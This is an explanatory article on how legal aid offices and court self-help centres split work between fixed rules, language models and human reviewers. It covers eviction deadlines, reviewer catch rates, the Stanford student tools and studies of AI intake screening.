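# Human–AI teams in legal aid and court self-help: dividing the work, reviewing AI output and keeping people safe

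## Legal aid, court self-help centres and the AI tools they use

A human–AI team is one or more people and an AI system that together produce a decision, an answer or a document. In legal aid and court self-help, these teams help people who have a civil legal problem, such as an eviction, a debt or a custody dispute, and cannot afford a lawyer. The AI system screens applicants, answers questions, drafts letters and court forms, or searches case files for mistakes and missing papers. In most teams, a staff member or volunteer must check the result before anyone acts on it, and much of the argument that the tools are safe depends on that check.

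### The institutions and the people in them

A legal aid office is a non-profit law firm for people who cannot pay. Its lawyers advise clients and represent them in court. Paralegals, who have legal training but no licence to practise, interview clients, collect documents and prepare forms. Supervisors, most of them experienced lawyers, assign cases and approve the work, and volunteers from law schools and commercial firms help make up for staff shortages. A case begins with intake, the first interview and screening, which establishes what the problem is and whether the office may take it. In the United States, much of the screening concerns income. The Legal Services Corporation, which Congress created in 1974, funds 129 of these organisations, and people qualify for their help if their income is no more than 125% of the federal poverty guidelines. In 2026 that limit was $41,250 a year for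 a family of four, according to the corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026).

Advice charities do similar work with fewer lawyers. Britain has many of them, and Citizens Advice is the best known. They help with benefits, debt, housing and immigration. AdviceUK, a membership body for such charities, estimates that the sector supports 2.8 million people a year; only 27% of its advisers have a formal qualification. In England and Wales, a person who is not a lawyer may give legal advice on most subjects, though immigration advice needs separate authorisation.

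A court self-help centre is part of the court. It serves self-represented litigants, people who take part in a court case without a lawyer, and may serve both sides of the same dispute. Its staff, whom some American courts call facilitators, explain procedure, find the right form and check completed forms for blanks. Some facilitators are lawyers, but they do not act as anyone's lawyer in this role.

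### Why demand exceeds supply

The US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people accused of a crime, but not to people facing eviction. The Indiana Citizen reported that the Legal Services Corporation expects legal aid offices to fully help 1.1 million of the 3.7 million people who seek their help, partly help 800,000 and turn away 1.8 million. At least 17 million more people never ask for help. Based on figures in the corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*, only 29% of those who get help have a lawyer for the whole case, and the rest get advice or brief service.

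The situation may now be worse than these estimates suggest. The finding that offices turn away 49% of eligible applicants comes from a 2022 study. Since 2023, according to the corporation's *Proposed cut to LSC would erase legal assistance for 2.8 million Americans*, the offices have lost more than $112 million, or over 30%, of their funding from other sources. In April 2026 the White House proposed ending the corporation's grants altogether.

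Hiring a few more lawyers would not close the gap. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI and access to justice* puts full representation at 40 to 200 hours a case, so a lawyer who works 1,600 hours a year could handle 8 to 40 such cases. Legal Aid of North Carolina has fewer than 200 lawyers, and its hotline at one point received over 300,000 calls a year, according to Poggio's *How K&L Gates And NC Legal Aid Use AI* (2026). That is more than 1,500 calls a year for each lawyer, or about six every working day.

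British charities are in a similar position. In a 2026 AdviceUK survey of nearly 200 member organisations, 48% had cut services in the past year, three quarters named rising demand as a main source of pressure, and 72% had staff working unpaid overtime. Shortages also pull managers into frontline work, according to Legal Futures' *Advice agencies call for national strategies to tackle "workforce crisis"*. The manager is often the obvious person to check an AI tool's output, so an office that buys software because its experienced staff have no time may be relying on those same staff to review it.

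### What a missed deadline can cost

KCRW's *Why so many Californians lose their evictions before trial* describes a couple, Orosco and Gonzalez, who had spent months asking their landlords to deal with mould, a sagging roof and holes in the floor. The landlords filed for eviction and blamed the family for the damage. Gonzalez said the rent was not the issue. At the time, California gave tenants five business days to respond in court, and the couple missed the deadline. They lost by default judgment, a ruling for the party that sued because the other side did not respond, so no judge decided who had caused the damage or who had to repair it.

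A law signed in 2024 has since doubled the time tenants have to ten court days, which exclude weekends and court holidays (CalMatters, 2024). If they miss the deadline, the landlord can still win the home back without a hearing (Legal Services of Northern California, *I was just served with court eviction papers*). According to LAist, researchers estimated that about 40% of California tenants lost their cases this way under the five-day rule, some of them with a valid defence.

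Besides filing on time, the tenant has to choose from more than a dozen possible legal defences on the answer form. A tenant who leaves out the landlord's failure to make repairs may lose the chance to argue it. A family can therefore lose its home because of a wrong date or an empty box, mistakes that software can make and a busy reviewer can miss.

### Legal information and legal advice

Legal information means general facts about law and procedure, while legal advice is a recommendation on what a particular person should do. A facilitator may tell a tenant that she has ten court days to respond, hand her the form and explain what each defence on it means. The tenant has to decide for herself whether to tick the box about repairs, because telling her what to do given her photographs and letters to her landlord would be legal advice.

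Courts hold their staff to this line partly because US states generally reserve legal advice for lawyers, and partly because a court must stay neutral between the parties. California Courts' *Ask for a default judgment*, a self-help page for landlords, illustrates the second reason. It explains how to ask for a default once the tenant's time to answer has run out, and points out that a landlord who waits gives the tenant longer to answer. The same court offers help to tenants who are trying to file an answer, so its staff could hardly coach both sides on how to win.

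The restriction matters most where people most want help. Scheree Gilchrist, the North Carolina office's chief innovation officer, told Poggio that users of its chatbot may type something as bare as "I'm being kicked out. What do I do?" General facts answer part of that question. A legal aid lawyer can also ask about the lease and the repairs, then recommend a course of action. Court staff cannot give that kind of help, and a court that runs a chatbot has to hold the software to the same limit.

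### How the tools work and how they go wrong

Most of the newer tools run on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It generates text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time, based on patterns in the enormous amount of text it was trained on. When someone asks how long a California tenant has to respond to an eviction, the model produces a likely continuation of the question. If most of the relevant training text dates from before 2025, that may be the old deadline of five days.

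Developers try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation. They assemble documents they trust, such as a legal aid office's own guides. When someone asks a question, software searches those documents for relevant passages and gives them to the language model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The North Carolina chatbot, LIA (Legal Information Assistant), works this way. Its developers have switched it between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while keeping the design.

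A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its sources. The best-known examples are invented court cases. The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner, which regulates lawyers in the Australian state of Victoria, notes in *Generative AI Use in the Legal Profession* (2026) that lawyers in several jurisdictions have incurred sanctions over hallucinated material. Retrieval makes hallucinations less likely but does not rule them out. For example, the California Courts page on defaults gives a deadline of ten court days for most tenants and fifteen for those who received the papers through a state programme that keeps their address confidential. A tool could fetch the right page and still give fifteen days to a tenant outside that programme, who would then file a week late.

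Volunteer lawyers from the firm K&L Gates test the chatbot LIA by writing questions its users might ask and comparing its answers with the source material. This should catch a deadline that the chatbot misstates, but it would not catch a guide that is itself out of date, so somebody also has to keep the documents current. The lawyers are testing sample questions, so when a tenant types in her own question, no lawyer reviews the answer before she sees it.

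### The reviewer's two kinds of mistake

A reviewer is the lawyer, supervisor, caseworker, court employee or trained volunteer who checks an AI output before it is used. Over-reliance is when a reviewer accepts an output that is wrong, and under-reliance is when they reject or ignore one that is right. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.

Suppose a tool drafts 100 answers to eviction lawsuits and 10 contain a serious error. A reviewer who corrects 6 of the 10 has a catch rate of 60%, and 4 tenants file a defective answer. If she also rejects 15 of the 90 sound drafts and rewrites them from scratch, nobody is harmed, but the office loses some of the time it hoped to save. She could reach a catch rate of 100% by redoing every draft herself, but then the tool would be useless. A catch rate therefore means little without the number of sound drafts the reviewer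 rejected and the hours she spent.

Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants, is one explanation for over-reliance. A reviewer may also pass a bad draft because she is tired, does not know the rule, or has nothing in front of her that would reveal the error. These causes have different remedies. For example, warning a volunteer against trusting the machine does little if she has never heard of the fifteen-day exception.

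### How widely legal aid uses AI

The most widely circulated figure for AI use in legal aid is 74%, from Everlaw's *The AI Advantage*, a survey of 112 legal aid professionals in May 2025. Everlaw, which sells software to lawyers, including AI tools, ran the survey with the National Legal Aid & Defender Association, the volunteering platform Paladin and the legal technology blog LawSites. The 74% is a share of individuals, several of whom may work in the same office. In its questionnaire, *Legal aid professionals*, Everlaw asked respondents how often "you, personally" use AI, but LawSites reported the result as the share of legal aid *organisations* using it. The figure also includes light users. About 40% used AI at least weekly, while 28% used it only occasionally, when a need arose.

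A survey from the same spring found much less use of AI. The New York State Bar Association approached 715 legal services staff between February and April 2025, and 206 responded. Most reported no active use of AI in their work, and about 1% called it "very" integrated, according to the association's *Report and Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026). Two thirds worried about inaccurate results. People who like AI may have been more willing to answer a software company's questions about it, and New York may have been slower to adopt it. Either way, 74% looks more like an upper limit for that period than an average.

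Everlaw also concluded that legal aid was adopting AI at twice the rate of the wider profession, where its earlier survey had put use at 37%. That comparison was weak because the earlier survey asked about generative AI and the later one about AI of any kind. It is also now out of date. In a vendor's survey that LawSites covered in *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026), nearly seven in ten legal professionals were using generative AI for work by autumn 2025. The State Bar of Texas reported in *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) that use of AI among Texas lawyers rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026.

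Few 2026 figures cover legal aid specifically. The closest is in the Pro Bono Institute's *How AI is Reshaping the Pro Bono Landscape* (2026), which found that 28% of 78 people at its annual conference were using AI in their pro bono work or planned to. The group included legal services staff as well as people from law firms and company legal departments. In Victoria, the regulator's 2025 survey of lawyers found that 27% of those in the community sector used AI, compared with 46% in law firms. Only 6.4% of the state's lawyers replied, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution, but the gap is the reverse of the one Everlaw found.

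Advisers may have to deal with AI output even in a charity that has bought no AI tool, because some clients use chatbots themselves. In a British survey in the winter of 2025–26, 16.3% of people with a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot about it, according to *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* by the law reform charity JUSTICE. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* reports that only 6% of AI users relied on it alone, and that AI users were somewhat more likely than others to have also gone to Citizens Advice or a helpline.

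Most lawyers who use AI say they check its output, as their professional duties require. In the Victorian survey, 89% of users said they took some step to ensure accuracy, and 76% said they compared the output with other sources. There is little evidence on how often these checks catch errors. Sargeant, in *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), mapped 45 AI and data tools in use or in development in the British justice system. Policy and judicial guidance there treat human oversight as the main safeguard, yet she found no evaluation of a deployed tool that examined whether the oversight was effective or whether staff could sustain it. Experiments with caseworkers and law students, and pilots in other countries, provide some of the missing evidence on the conditions under which a human reviewer makes such a tool safe.

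## Dividing tasks between fixed rules, AI and people

Preparing a tenant's answer to an eviction lawsuit involves counting days, reading the landlord's notice, interviewing the tenant, choosing defences and filling in a form. A legal aid office that wants to use software has to consider each step separately, because the steps go wrong in different ways. It makes sense to map the steps as staff carry them out now, then use fixed rules wherever they are sufficient. The office can then use a language model only for steps that require interpreting ordinary language, and have people make the decisions that are ambiguous or hard to undo.

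A fixed rule is an instruction that a programmer writes into conventional software, and it gives the same result every time for the same facts. Counting court days suits a fixed rule. A California tenant who receives the court papers in person on Monday 7 December 2026 has until Monday 21 December to answer, and a few lines of code can work that out. A language model would usually get the date right, but somebody would have to check it every time. With a tested rule, staff need to check only that they entered the right date and that the law has not changed.

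### Mapping the work

*AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a Stanford course in which five student teams built tools with three legal aid organisations from January to June. Several teams started without a map of the existing workflow and learned that they needed one. The team building a telephone intake system traced some of its worst bugs to handoffs it had designed before it understood how the existing hotline worked.

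The eviction-notice team had the narrower task of finding legal defects in the warning notice a landlord gives before suing. The students later realised that this analysis feeds into form UD-105, the answer the tenant files in court, and that most of the defences on the form come from talking to the tenant. They had treated the interview as an addition to the document analysis, but it was closer to being the main job.

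A useful map of the work records who does each step now, what information they need, who receives the result and what happens to the client if it is wrong. Both managers and frontline staff need to contribute. Hagan and Al Haider found that teams who heard only from managers built tools that frontline staff had no time or need to use, while teams who heard only from frontline staff risked solving a daily annoyance that the organisation would not pay to fix. An office with no map yet can borrow some divisions from Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Tasks for AI in the Access to Justice Domain* (2025), which, for example, separates filling in a standard form, drafting an expert document and checking a finished document.

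A lawyer should also review the map, because some steps that look like conveniences are legal decisions. A Stanford team built a chatbot that interviews tenants with disabilities and drafts letters asking landlords for changes to the home. An early version let tenants choose how long the landlord had to respond, and in testing, distressed users demanded changes within 24 hours. The partner organisation pointed out that the response period was a legal matter, so the team replaced the choice with a standard period.

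### Three tests for each step

For each step on the map, the office can ask whether a mistake can be reversed, whether a competent person will see it in time, and whether checking an answer is quicker than producing one.

Reversibility depends on what happens to the output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, contrasts drafting an email with sending it. In a clinic, the equivalent of sending is filing an answer with the court. A paralegal can easily correct the answer before it is filed, but a defence left out of the filed version may be permanently lost.

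A competent person has to know the rule and see the output in time to act. Both conditions can fail in expungement, the clearing of a criminal record. The client never sees the screening tool. If the tool wrongly marks a charge as eligible and the lawyer misses the error, the client may learn of it months later, when a court rejects the petition and it is too late to fix the mistake.

The time it takes to check an answer is the easiest of the three to put into numbers. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. If the worker finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Let *a* be the chance that the AI system gets the task right, *w* the chance that the worker does, and *f* the share of AI errors she finds. The chance of a correct result after checking is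 then:

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f* × *w*

In one illustration, an AI system is right 65% of the time and a worker 75%. If the worker passes on all of the AI's output unchecked, quality falls from 75% to 65%. If she finds 80% of its errors, quality rises to 86%. She needs to find about 38% of them to match the 75% she achieves alone.

Suppose the task takes two hours by hand. A worker who finds 80% of the errors redoes 28% of the drafts, which takes an average of 34 minutes per draft. Checking therefore has to take less than 86 minutes per draft for the tool to save time. That limit applies if she never rejects a good draft. If she rejects one in six, it falls to about 73 minutes.

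A model by Huang and colleagues also suggests asking whether a particular reviewer has the knowledge and time to do the job, rather than just writing "volunteer reviews" on the map. The worker has to make the effort to check, while the institution bears much of the harm from an error. In the model, a small difference in checking skill can lead one rational worker to check carefully and another to pass everything on. A better AI system can make the problem worse by giving some workers more reason to stop checking. These results come from mathematical analysis rather than from observing real caseworkers.

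Under these tests, a person should make the decision if it cannot be reversed and nobody competent would otherwise see it in time. If checking a language model's output would take as long as doing the work, the model saves no time, so the office should use a fixed rule or leave the step as it is. A language model is most useful for a draft that a reviewer can check quickly and correct before it leaves the office.

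Software engineers have reached similar conclusions about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions on their own. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) rules out using an agent if a fixed workflow already performs adequately, if nobody can verify the outcome, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Under the last condition, an agent should not file a tenant's answer without review, even if the draft is good.

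### What legal aid staff chose for themselves

Legal aid staff were applying a rough version of these tests before anyone designed workflows around them. For *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) surveyed 202 legal aid professionals and gave 91 people access to paid AI tools for up to two months. They released draft results in March 2024 and believed theirs was the first field study of lawyers using generative AI. The tools included GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the study is better evidence of how people chose tasks than of what current AI can do.

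Participants mostly used the tools for summaries, preliminary research, first drafts, and translation into plainer or more accessible language. On Legal Talk Network's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* (2024), Chien said that many legal aid lawyers have no time to double-check everything, so they saved time by using AI where precision mattered less. On the same programme, Bréyon Austin, whose organisation runs a free drop-in clinic in San Francisco, gave the example of her volunteers, who have about an hour with each client and could spend 20 minutes or more of it looking up local rules. With AI, they still had to check the results, but they got them almost at once and had more time to talk to the client.

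Some of these tasks are riskier than they look. A reviewer can check what a summary includes against the original, but she can find what it leaves out only by reading the whole document, which the summary was supposed to spare her. A translation into a language that nobody in the office reads is even harder to check. Even so, summaries, research and translation were still among the common uses in Everlaw's 2025 survey, according to LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025).

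Chien and Kim reported that 90% of participants felt more productive and 75% intended to keep using the tools. Only a quarter described the gain as medium to high, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. Everyone in the trial had access to AI, so the trial had no comparison group working without it.

Chien and Kim randomly chose some participants to receive examples from colleagues, office hours and individual help as well as access to the AI tools. In that group, 88% reported that the tools had a positive effect, against 62% of those with access alone. Women had been a third as likely as men to be using AI before the trial, but by the end the difference in outcomes had disappeared. People who receive personal help may rate the tools more favourably, and a positive experience doesn't show that they caught the AI's errors. Still, the 26-point gap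 suggests that offices should budget for help as well as software.

Keeping AI away from precise work limits its risks but leaves staff to do the slow parts of a court filing. The Stanford teams worked on documents that require precision, and three of their designs show how to separate out the parts that need it.

### Three designs from Stanford

None of the five tools was ready for wide release in summer 2026, and most of the students had never built an AI tool before. The projects therefore provide evidence about design problems but little about how the tools would perform with real clients.

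About one in four Oklahomans has a criminal record, and many could have part of it expunged. To find out who qualifies, a lawyer has to apply the state's rules to every charge. For the expungement screener, the team encoded the Oklahoma statutes as a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question until the software reaches a result. In a simplified branch, the first question might be whether the offence is on a list of exclusions, and the next whether the waiting period has passed. The team used AI only for one narrow classification step.

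This design suits the routine parts, such as looking up a statute or working out a waiting period. For ambiguous wording in a charge, borderline categories and records spread across several counties, the screener is designed to slow the process with a warning that the user must read and acknowledge. The lawyer then makes the decision and, if she overrules the software, records why.

An outdated fixed rule produces the same wrong answer for every client it applies to. The Oklahoma statute was changing while the students worked. For example, the Oklahoma Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 2030* (2026) proposed to amend the section on who may apply for expungement, which legislators had already amended in 2024. The team therefore designed a page where legal staff can edit the waiting periods and lists of offences in plain language, without waiting for a programmer. The software logs each change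 and reruns a set of test cases before the new rule takes effect.

**The eviction-notice detector.** In California, a three-day notice for unpaid rent must state the amount due and the name, telephone number and address of the person to pay (code sections published by Madera County Superior Court, 2025). The amount must not include extras such as late fees, according to Santa Clara County Superior Court. If the landlord gets these details wrong, the tenant may have a defence.

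The team began with pattern matching, using software to search the text for particular words and formats. This had the advantages of making the students define each defect exactly and keeping client data on local machines. But accuracy stalled at about 20%. Landlords can describe the same thing in many ways, and a search for "late fee" will not find an "administrative charge" added to the rent.

The students then switched to a language model, with a rubric of written criteria for each defect. Each rubric names the kind of check and the statute, states what should and should not trigger a flag, and requires the model to quote the words in the notice that support its finding. For late fees, the trigger might be a demand that includes any charge other than rent. A notice that mentions the lease's late-fee policy without demanding the money should not trigger the flag. The model has to recognise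 either situation however the landlord words it, but the rubric fixes the legal test.

Hagan and Al Haider call this version promising but do not give an accuracy figure to compare with the 20%. Its rules are easy to maintain because each defect is described in a short paragraph of plain English. When the law changes, a paralegal can rewrite the description and the team can run the tool on its test notices again.

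A tenant who has lost by default can file a motion to set aside, which asks the court to reopen the case, and has to explain in a sworn declaration why she did not respond. The team divided the work on this document by type of text. The citations and legal argument come from templates that lawyers have reviewed. The software chooses among these templates, and the language model never writes or alters legal authority.

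The model handles only the tenant's story, turning a jumbled account of, say, a hospital stay and papers left with a neighbour into a clear statement. Every sentence must trace back to something the tenant said or a document she uploaded. The lawyer therefore has no citations to check and can concentrate on whether the facts are right. The team also decided that a tenant should not use the tool without a trained person, because she could not judge the result herself.

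A letter based on a template can still leave out an important fact. The student team drafting letters for tenants with disabilities found that in a long conversation the model could lose something the tenant had said early on, such as a request to keep an emotional support animal. The finished letter read well but left out the reason the tenant had asked for help. To prevent this, the students saved each important fact in a structured record as the tenant supplied it, then drafted the letter from that record. A reviewer can then check the letter against a short list of requests, which is much quicker than rereading the conversation.

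### Why teams differed on speed and accuracy

The eviction-notice team concluded that speed mattered more than accuracy for a lawyer working against a deadline in a courthouse hallway. It preferred a 70% accurate tool that takes five minutes, plus five minutes of a lawyer's time, to a 90% accurate tool that takes 20 minutes. The telephone intake team put accuracy first, because a wrongful rejection ends the call before anyone has looked at the case. Hagan and Al Haider reconcile these conclusions by asking where a mistake becomes irreversible and whether an expert is there to catch it.

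That explains the disagreement well, but the case for speed depends heavily on how many errors the lawyer catches. Out of 100 notices, the slower tool gets 10 wrong and the faster one 30. To match the slower tool's unreviewed output, a lawyer using the faster one has to correct 20 of the 30 errors, or two thirds, at five minutes a notice. The team also argued that a tool with 70% accuracy and compulsory sign-off by a lawyer is safer than one with 95% accuracy and no oversight. That is true only if the lawyer corrects more than 25 of the 30 errors, or 83%.

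The team used these figures to illustrate its reasoning and did not measure how many errors lawyers caught. It also found that two experienced reviewers who labelled the same invented notices disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the model. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been matters on which lawyers differ, and a hurried reviewer will not settle those in five minutes. An office that wants to choose speed should first test its own reviewers on notices with known errors, recording how long they take and how many errors they find.

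### An eviction-answer clinic, step by step

Stanford Legal Design Lab's *New Tech-Powered Ways to Get People Legal Help* imagines a rural clinic with two lawyers and one paralegal. Before the appointment, software interviews the tenant by text message or phone, fetches the court record and drafts the tenant's answer. At the clinic, the paralegal confirms the facts with the tenant, and a lawyer reviews the draft and signs off. The essay projects 20 minutes of review instead of two hours of drafting, and 70 tenants seen on a Friday, up from 15.

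Those numbers are inconsistent. Seventy reviews of 20 minutes would take more than 23 hours, or nearly 12 hours for each lawyer. If the two lawyers worked a seven-hour day without breaks, they could give each tenant 12 minutes. At 20 minutes each, they could see 42 tenants, which would still be a large improvement on 15.

Plans should therefore include time for review from the start. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for human–AI teams, recommends budgeting hours for checking and keeping a register of what has been delegated, why, and how well it has gone. It also warns that organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and more, so staff should be able to take a task back without embarrassment.

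A California clinic also has to allow for cases in which the usual form is the wrong response. A tenant who believes the landlord did not deliver the court papers properly may file a motion to quash service, and one who believes the notice or the complaint is defective may file a demurrer, according to Orange County Superior Court's *I Have Been Sued (Tenant)*. For a tenant who does file an answer, the steps from Kern County Superior Court (2026) include signing the last page and making two copies of everything. Such a clinic could divide its work like this:

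| Step | Who or what does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the filing deadline | Fixed rule, after the paralegal confirms when and how the tenant received the papers | The counting is mechanical, but a wrong starting date can lead to a default judgment |
| Copy names, address and case number onto the form | Fixed rule, from the court record | Nothing needs interpreting, and the tenant can spot a mistake at the appointment |
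| Look for defects in the landlord's notice | Language model with a rubric for each defect; a lawyer checks each finding and looks for missed defects | Landlords' wording varies, and comparing a short notice with a list is quick |
| Ask about repairs, payments and the landlord's conduct | Paralegal, with a fixed list of questions | Most defences come from the tenant, and a reviewer cannot see a fact that nobody asked about |
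| Turn the tenant's account into a short statement | Language model, from a saved list of facts; the paralegal reads it back | The tenant is there to correct it before filing |
| Add the legal wording for each defence | Fixed templates that a lawyer has approved | An invented citation could damage the case, and checking new legal text each time is slow |
| Choose between an answer, a motion to quash and a demurrer | Lawyer | The choice needs legal judgement and may be hard to undo |
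| Decide which defences to raise | Lawyer, with the tenant | The tenant may lose a defence that the answer leaves out |
| Check for blank fields and a missing signature | Fixed rule | Software can do this in seconds on every form |
| Approve the answer and file it | The lawyer approves, the tenant signs, and staff make the copies and file | This is the last chance to correct a mistake cheaply |

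## Intake: screening people who ask for help

A legal aid office decides whether it can take a tenant's case before she meets a paralegal at an eviction clinic, and that decision is harder to review than anything in her file. A lawyer who reviews a draft answer can notice a missing defence, but if an intake tool wrongly tells a tenant that she does not qualify, she hangs up and the office has no client, no document and usually no complaint.

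Staff soon notice wrongful acceptances. A paralegal discovers in the first interview that the applicant lives in the wrong county or earns too much, and she will object if it keeps happening. An office that adjusts its tool in response to staff complaints will therefore tend to make it reject more people. To find the wrongful rejections, the office has to record everyone the tool would turn away and have a person review those cases.

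### From the applicant's account to a decision

Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes a prototype that students built with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California. The society's staff apply more than 30 eligibility rules in 20- to 30-minute interviews, and callers can wait an hour or more at busy times to reach them.

An AI intake starts with the applicant's account, which may not sound like a legal problem. *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) recounts an interview that one of its authors, then a new lawyer, had with a woman who swore that a voodoo doll was harming her. After enough questions, the lawyer learned that a housemate was making violent threats and helped the woman get a restraining order.

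The tool then asks follow-up questions. If a tenant writes that she is being evicted for not paying rent, the San Bernardino prototype asks whether she has received court papers or only a notice from her landlord. Her answers help the tool classify the problem, for example as an eviction lawsuit or an illegal lockout. Next it applies the office's eligibility rules. Fixed rules can check citizenship and income, while a language model interprets the tenant's story.

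Finally, the tool writes a summary for staff, with important dates and anything urgent, and attaches the transcript. A staff member checks whether the applicant is eligible, contacts her and decides what the office will do. The staff member may need to read the transcript as well as the summary. In one test, the prototype's summary covered an eviction but did not point out a possible claim about mould, which the lawyers thought a human intake worker would have flagged.

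### An early test in Missouri

Besides income limits, legal aid offices have priorities that call for judgement, such as whether a home's disrepair is severe. These priorities can change from week to week as grants start and end. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) tested whether language models could apply them directly from the guidelines that staff use. They wrote 16 housing scenarios from ChatGPT drafts and decided whether each of three Missouri offices should accept the applicant, deny them or ask a question. They then tested eight models on the 48 combinations of scenario and office.

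GPT-4-turbo did best, agreeing with the human label in 81% of combinations. Its F1 score, which combines how often a model's labels were right with how many of the correct labels it found, was 0.82. The other seven models had F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.69. GPT-4-turbo had an advantage because the researchers had used it to refine their instructions. All eight models are now several generations old, so their mistakes are more informative than their ranking.

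Across the eight models, the researchers counted 83 unnecessary questions, 49 wrongful acceptances and only 3 wrongful denials. They concluded that even the weakest models could be safe for screening, because they tended to ask or accept when in doubt. But most of the models rarely denied anyone. The published scores imply that the eight models together denied only 88 of the 200 combinations that called for it. The two models that denied the most, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, made all three wrongful denials. GPT-4-turbo made one, out of just eight combinations in which the tenant qualified under the St Louis office's rules. An office that wants to save more time by having a tool screen out more people should expect more of these mistakes.

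The researchers also appear to have mislabeled a scenario in which a landlord had threatened to throw out a tenant with a support animal. They marked it as a denial for the Kansas City office, but GPT-4-turbo generated questions about which city the tenant lived in and whether the landlord had gone to court. Those questions were appropriate because the office helps Kansas City tenants at risk of eviction even before a lawsuit. The researchers did not test intake workers on the same scenarios, so the study cannot show whether the models were better or worse than the staff they would assist.

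Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?* reports that by April 2025 the tool was live on a Missouri website for tenants and cost about 5 cents per use. The tool predicts what the office will say. Applicants can still call regardless of the prediction, so the office can correct a wrong one. But a tenant who reads that she probably does not qualify may decide against waiting on hold for hours to find out.

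### Asking for the missing fact

A managing attorney at the St Louis office also reviewed 11 simulated conversations with the Missouri tool. She judged the result correct in 73% of them, but in 63% the tool had missed a follow-up question that would have improved the intake.

Follow-up questions matter because applicants often do not know which facts are important. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 undergraduates read about real Chinese civil cases and then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the person suing. Law students included 87% of the key details and the other students 68%, in messages of similar length.

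Steenhuis and Harvey studied follow-up questions in FETCH, a tool that matches people who contact the Oregon State Bar with a suitable lawyer. Three inexpensive language models each propose questions, and a fourth merges the duplicates and simplifies the wording. Staff who tried an early version complained about unexplained abbreviations and questions the applicant had already answered. An AI grader rated two versions with rewritten instructions more favorably than an experienced lawyer did. The lawyer disliked most of the questions from both.

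The researchers then replaced GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, with the full GPT-5 for both proposing and merging questions. This would add a projected $300 a year to the state bar's costs. Staff said the questions became more readable and relevant, though Steenhuis and Harvey have not yet measured the improvement.

To test whether FETCH's questions helped, the researchers created 200 "flip" scenarios, each with a hidden fact meant to change the case's category. In one, a person has hurt their knee, which looks like a personal injury case. The hidden fact is that they were stocking shelves at a part-time job when it happened, which makes it a workers' compensation case. The test revealed the hidden fact only if FETCH asked a question that the fact would answer.

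FETCH asked such a question in 138 scenarios, or 69%. The new information corrected 18 classifications that had been wrong and spoiled 4 that had been right. That is a good ratio, but many other classifications stayed the same when the hidden fact should have changed them. FETCH reached the expected final category in 90 of the 138, which means that it both uncovered the fact and used it correctly in only 45% of all 200 scenarios. The results varied widely by type of problem:

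| What the tool had to distinguish (20 scenarios each) | Asked a question that revealed the fact | Then chose the expected category |
|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving charge or driving-licence case | 20 | 18 |
| Tenant's case or landlord's case | 19 | 18 |
| Workers' compensation or personal injury | 19 | 5 |
| General employment dispute or state-agency hearing | 4 | 0 |
| General family case or domestic violence | 2 | 2 |

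In the injury scenarios, FETCH nearly always asked the right question but often kept the old category after getting the answer. A reviewer who reads the transcript can correct the category. In the domestic violence scenarios, FETCH almost never asked the right question, so the reviewer would see nothing in the transcript to alert her.

Newer models still have trouble asking for missing details. Claude Opus 5 did this best in the LexPilot tests, yet in 26% of incomplete consultations it failed to ask even one valid question in two attempts. Asking more questions is not enough, since three leading models predicted the court's decision less accurately after questions that missed the point than with no questions.

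*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) tested AI models with simulated clients in American and Chinese cases. The best model, GPT-5.5, met 58% of the legal experts' criteria for follow-up and verification questions. Models did worse with withdrawn or deferential clients, and real clients may hold back for reasons such as shame or fear.

### Screening for domestic violence

Experts recommend asking about domestic violence in every family-law intake, but FETCH had no instruction to do so. The San Bernardino prototype had instructions for when a client mentioned domestic violence, which were to check that she was safe and ask whether she had a restraining order or needed emergency help, but these did not help clients who did not mention it.

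A more reliable method is to use a dedicated panel, a fixed set of questions put to every family-law applicant regardless of how the language model interprets their story. The best evidence comes from health care. In a randomised trial by Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues (2024), *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence*, patients answered questions privately on the examination-room computer, which discreetly alerted the clinician. The share of patients screened rose from 45% to 65%, and the share identified as having experienced violence in the past year rose from 0.1% with the earlier spoken questions to 1.5%.

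One question is not enough to screen for intimate partner violence. *Single Question vs Ongoing Violence Assessment Tool for Intimate Partner Violence Screening* found that asking emergency department patients whether someone had hit, kicked, punched or otherwise hurt them missed about half the cases that a longer questionnaire identified. The single question was only seven seconds faster than a four-question tool, which did slightly better but still missed many cases. A question about physical injury could also miss a woman whose partner controls her by withholding money.

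A legal aid applicant may be at home with her abuser in the next room. The intake tool should therefore first ask whether she can answer safely and how staff can contact her, and offer her help from a person instead.

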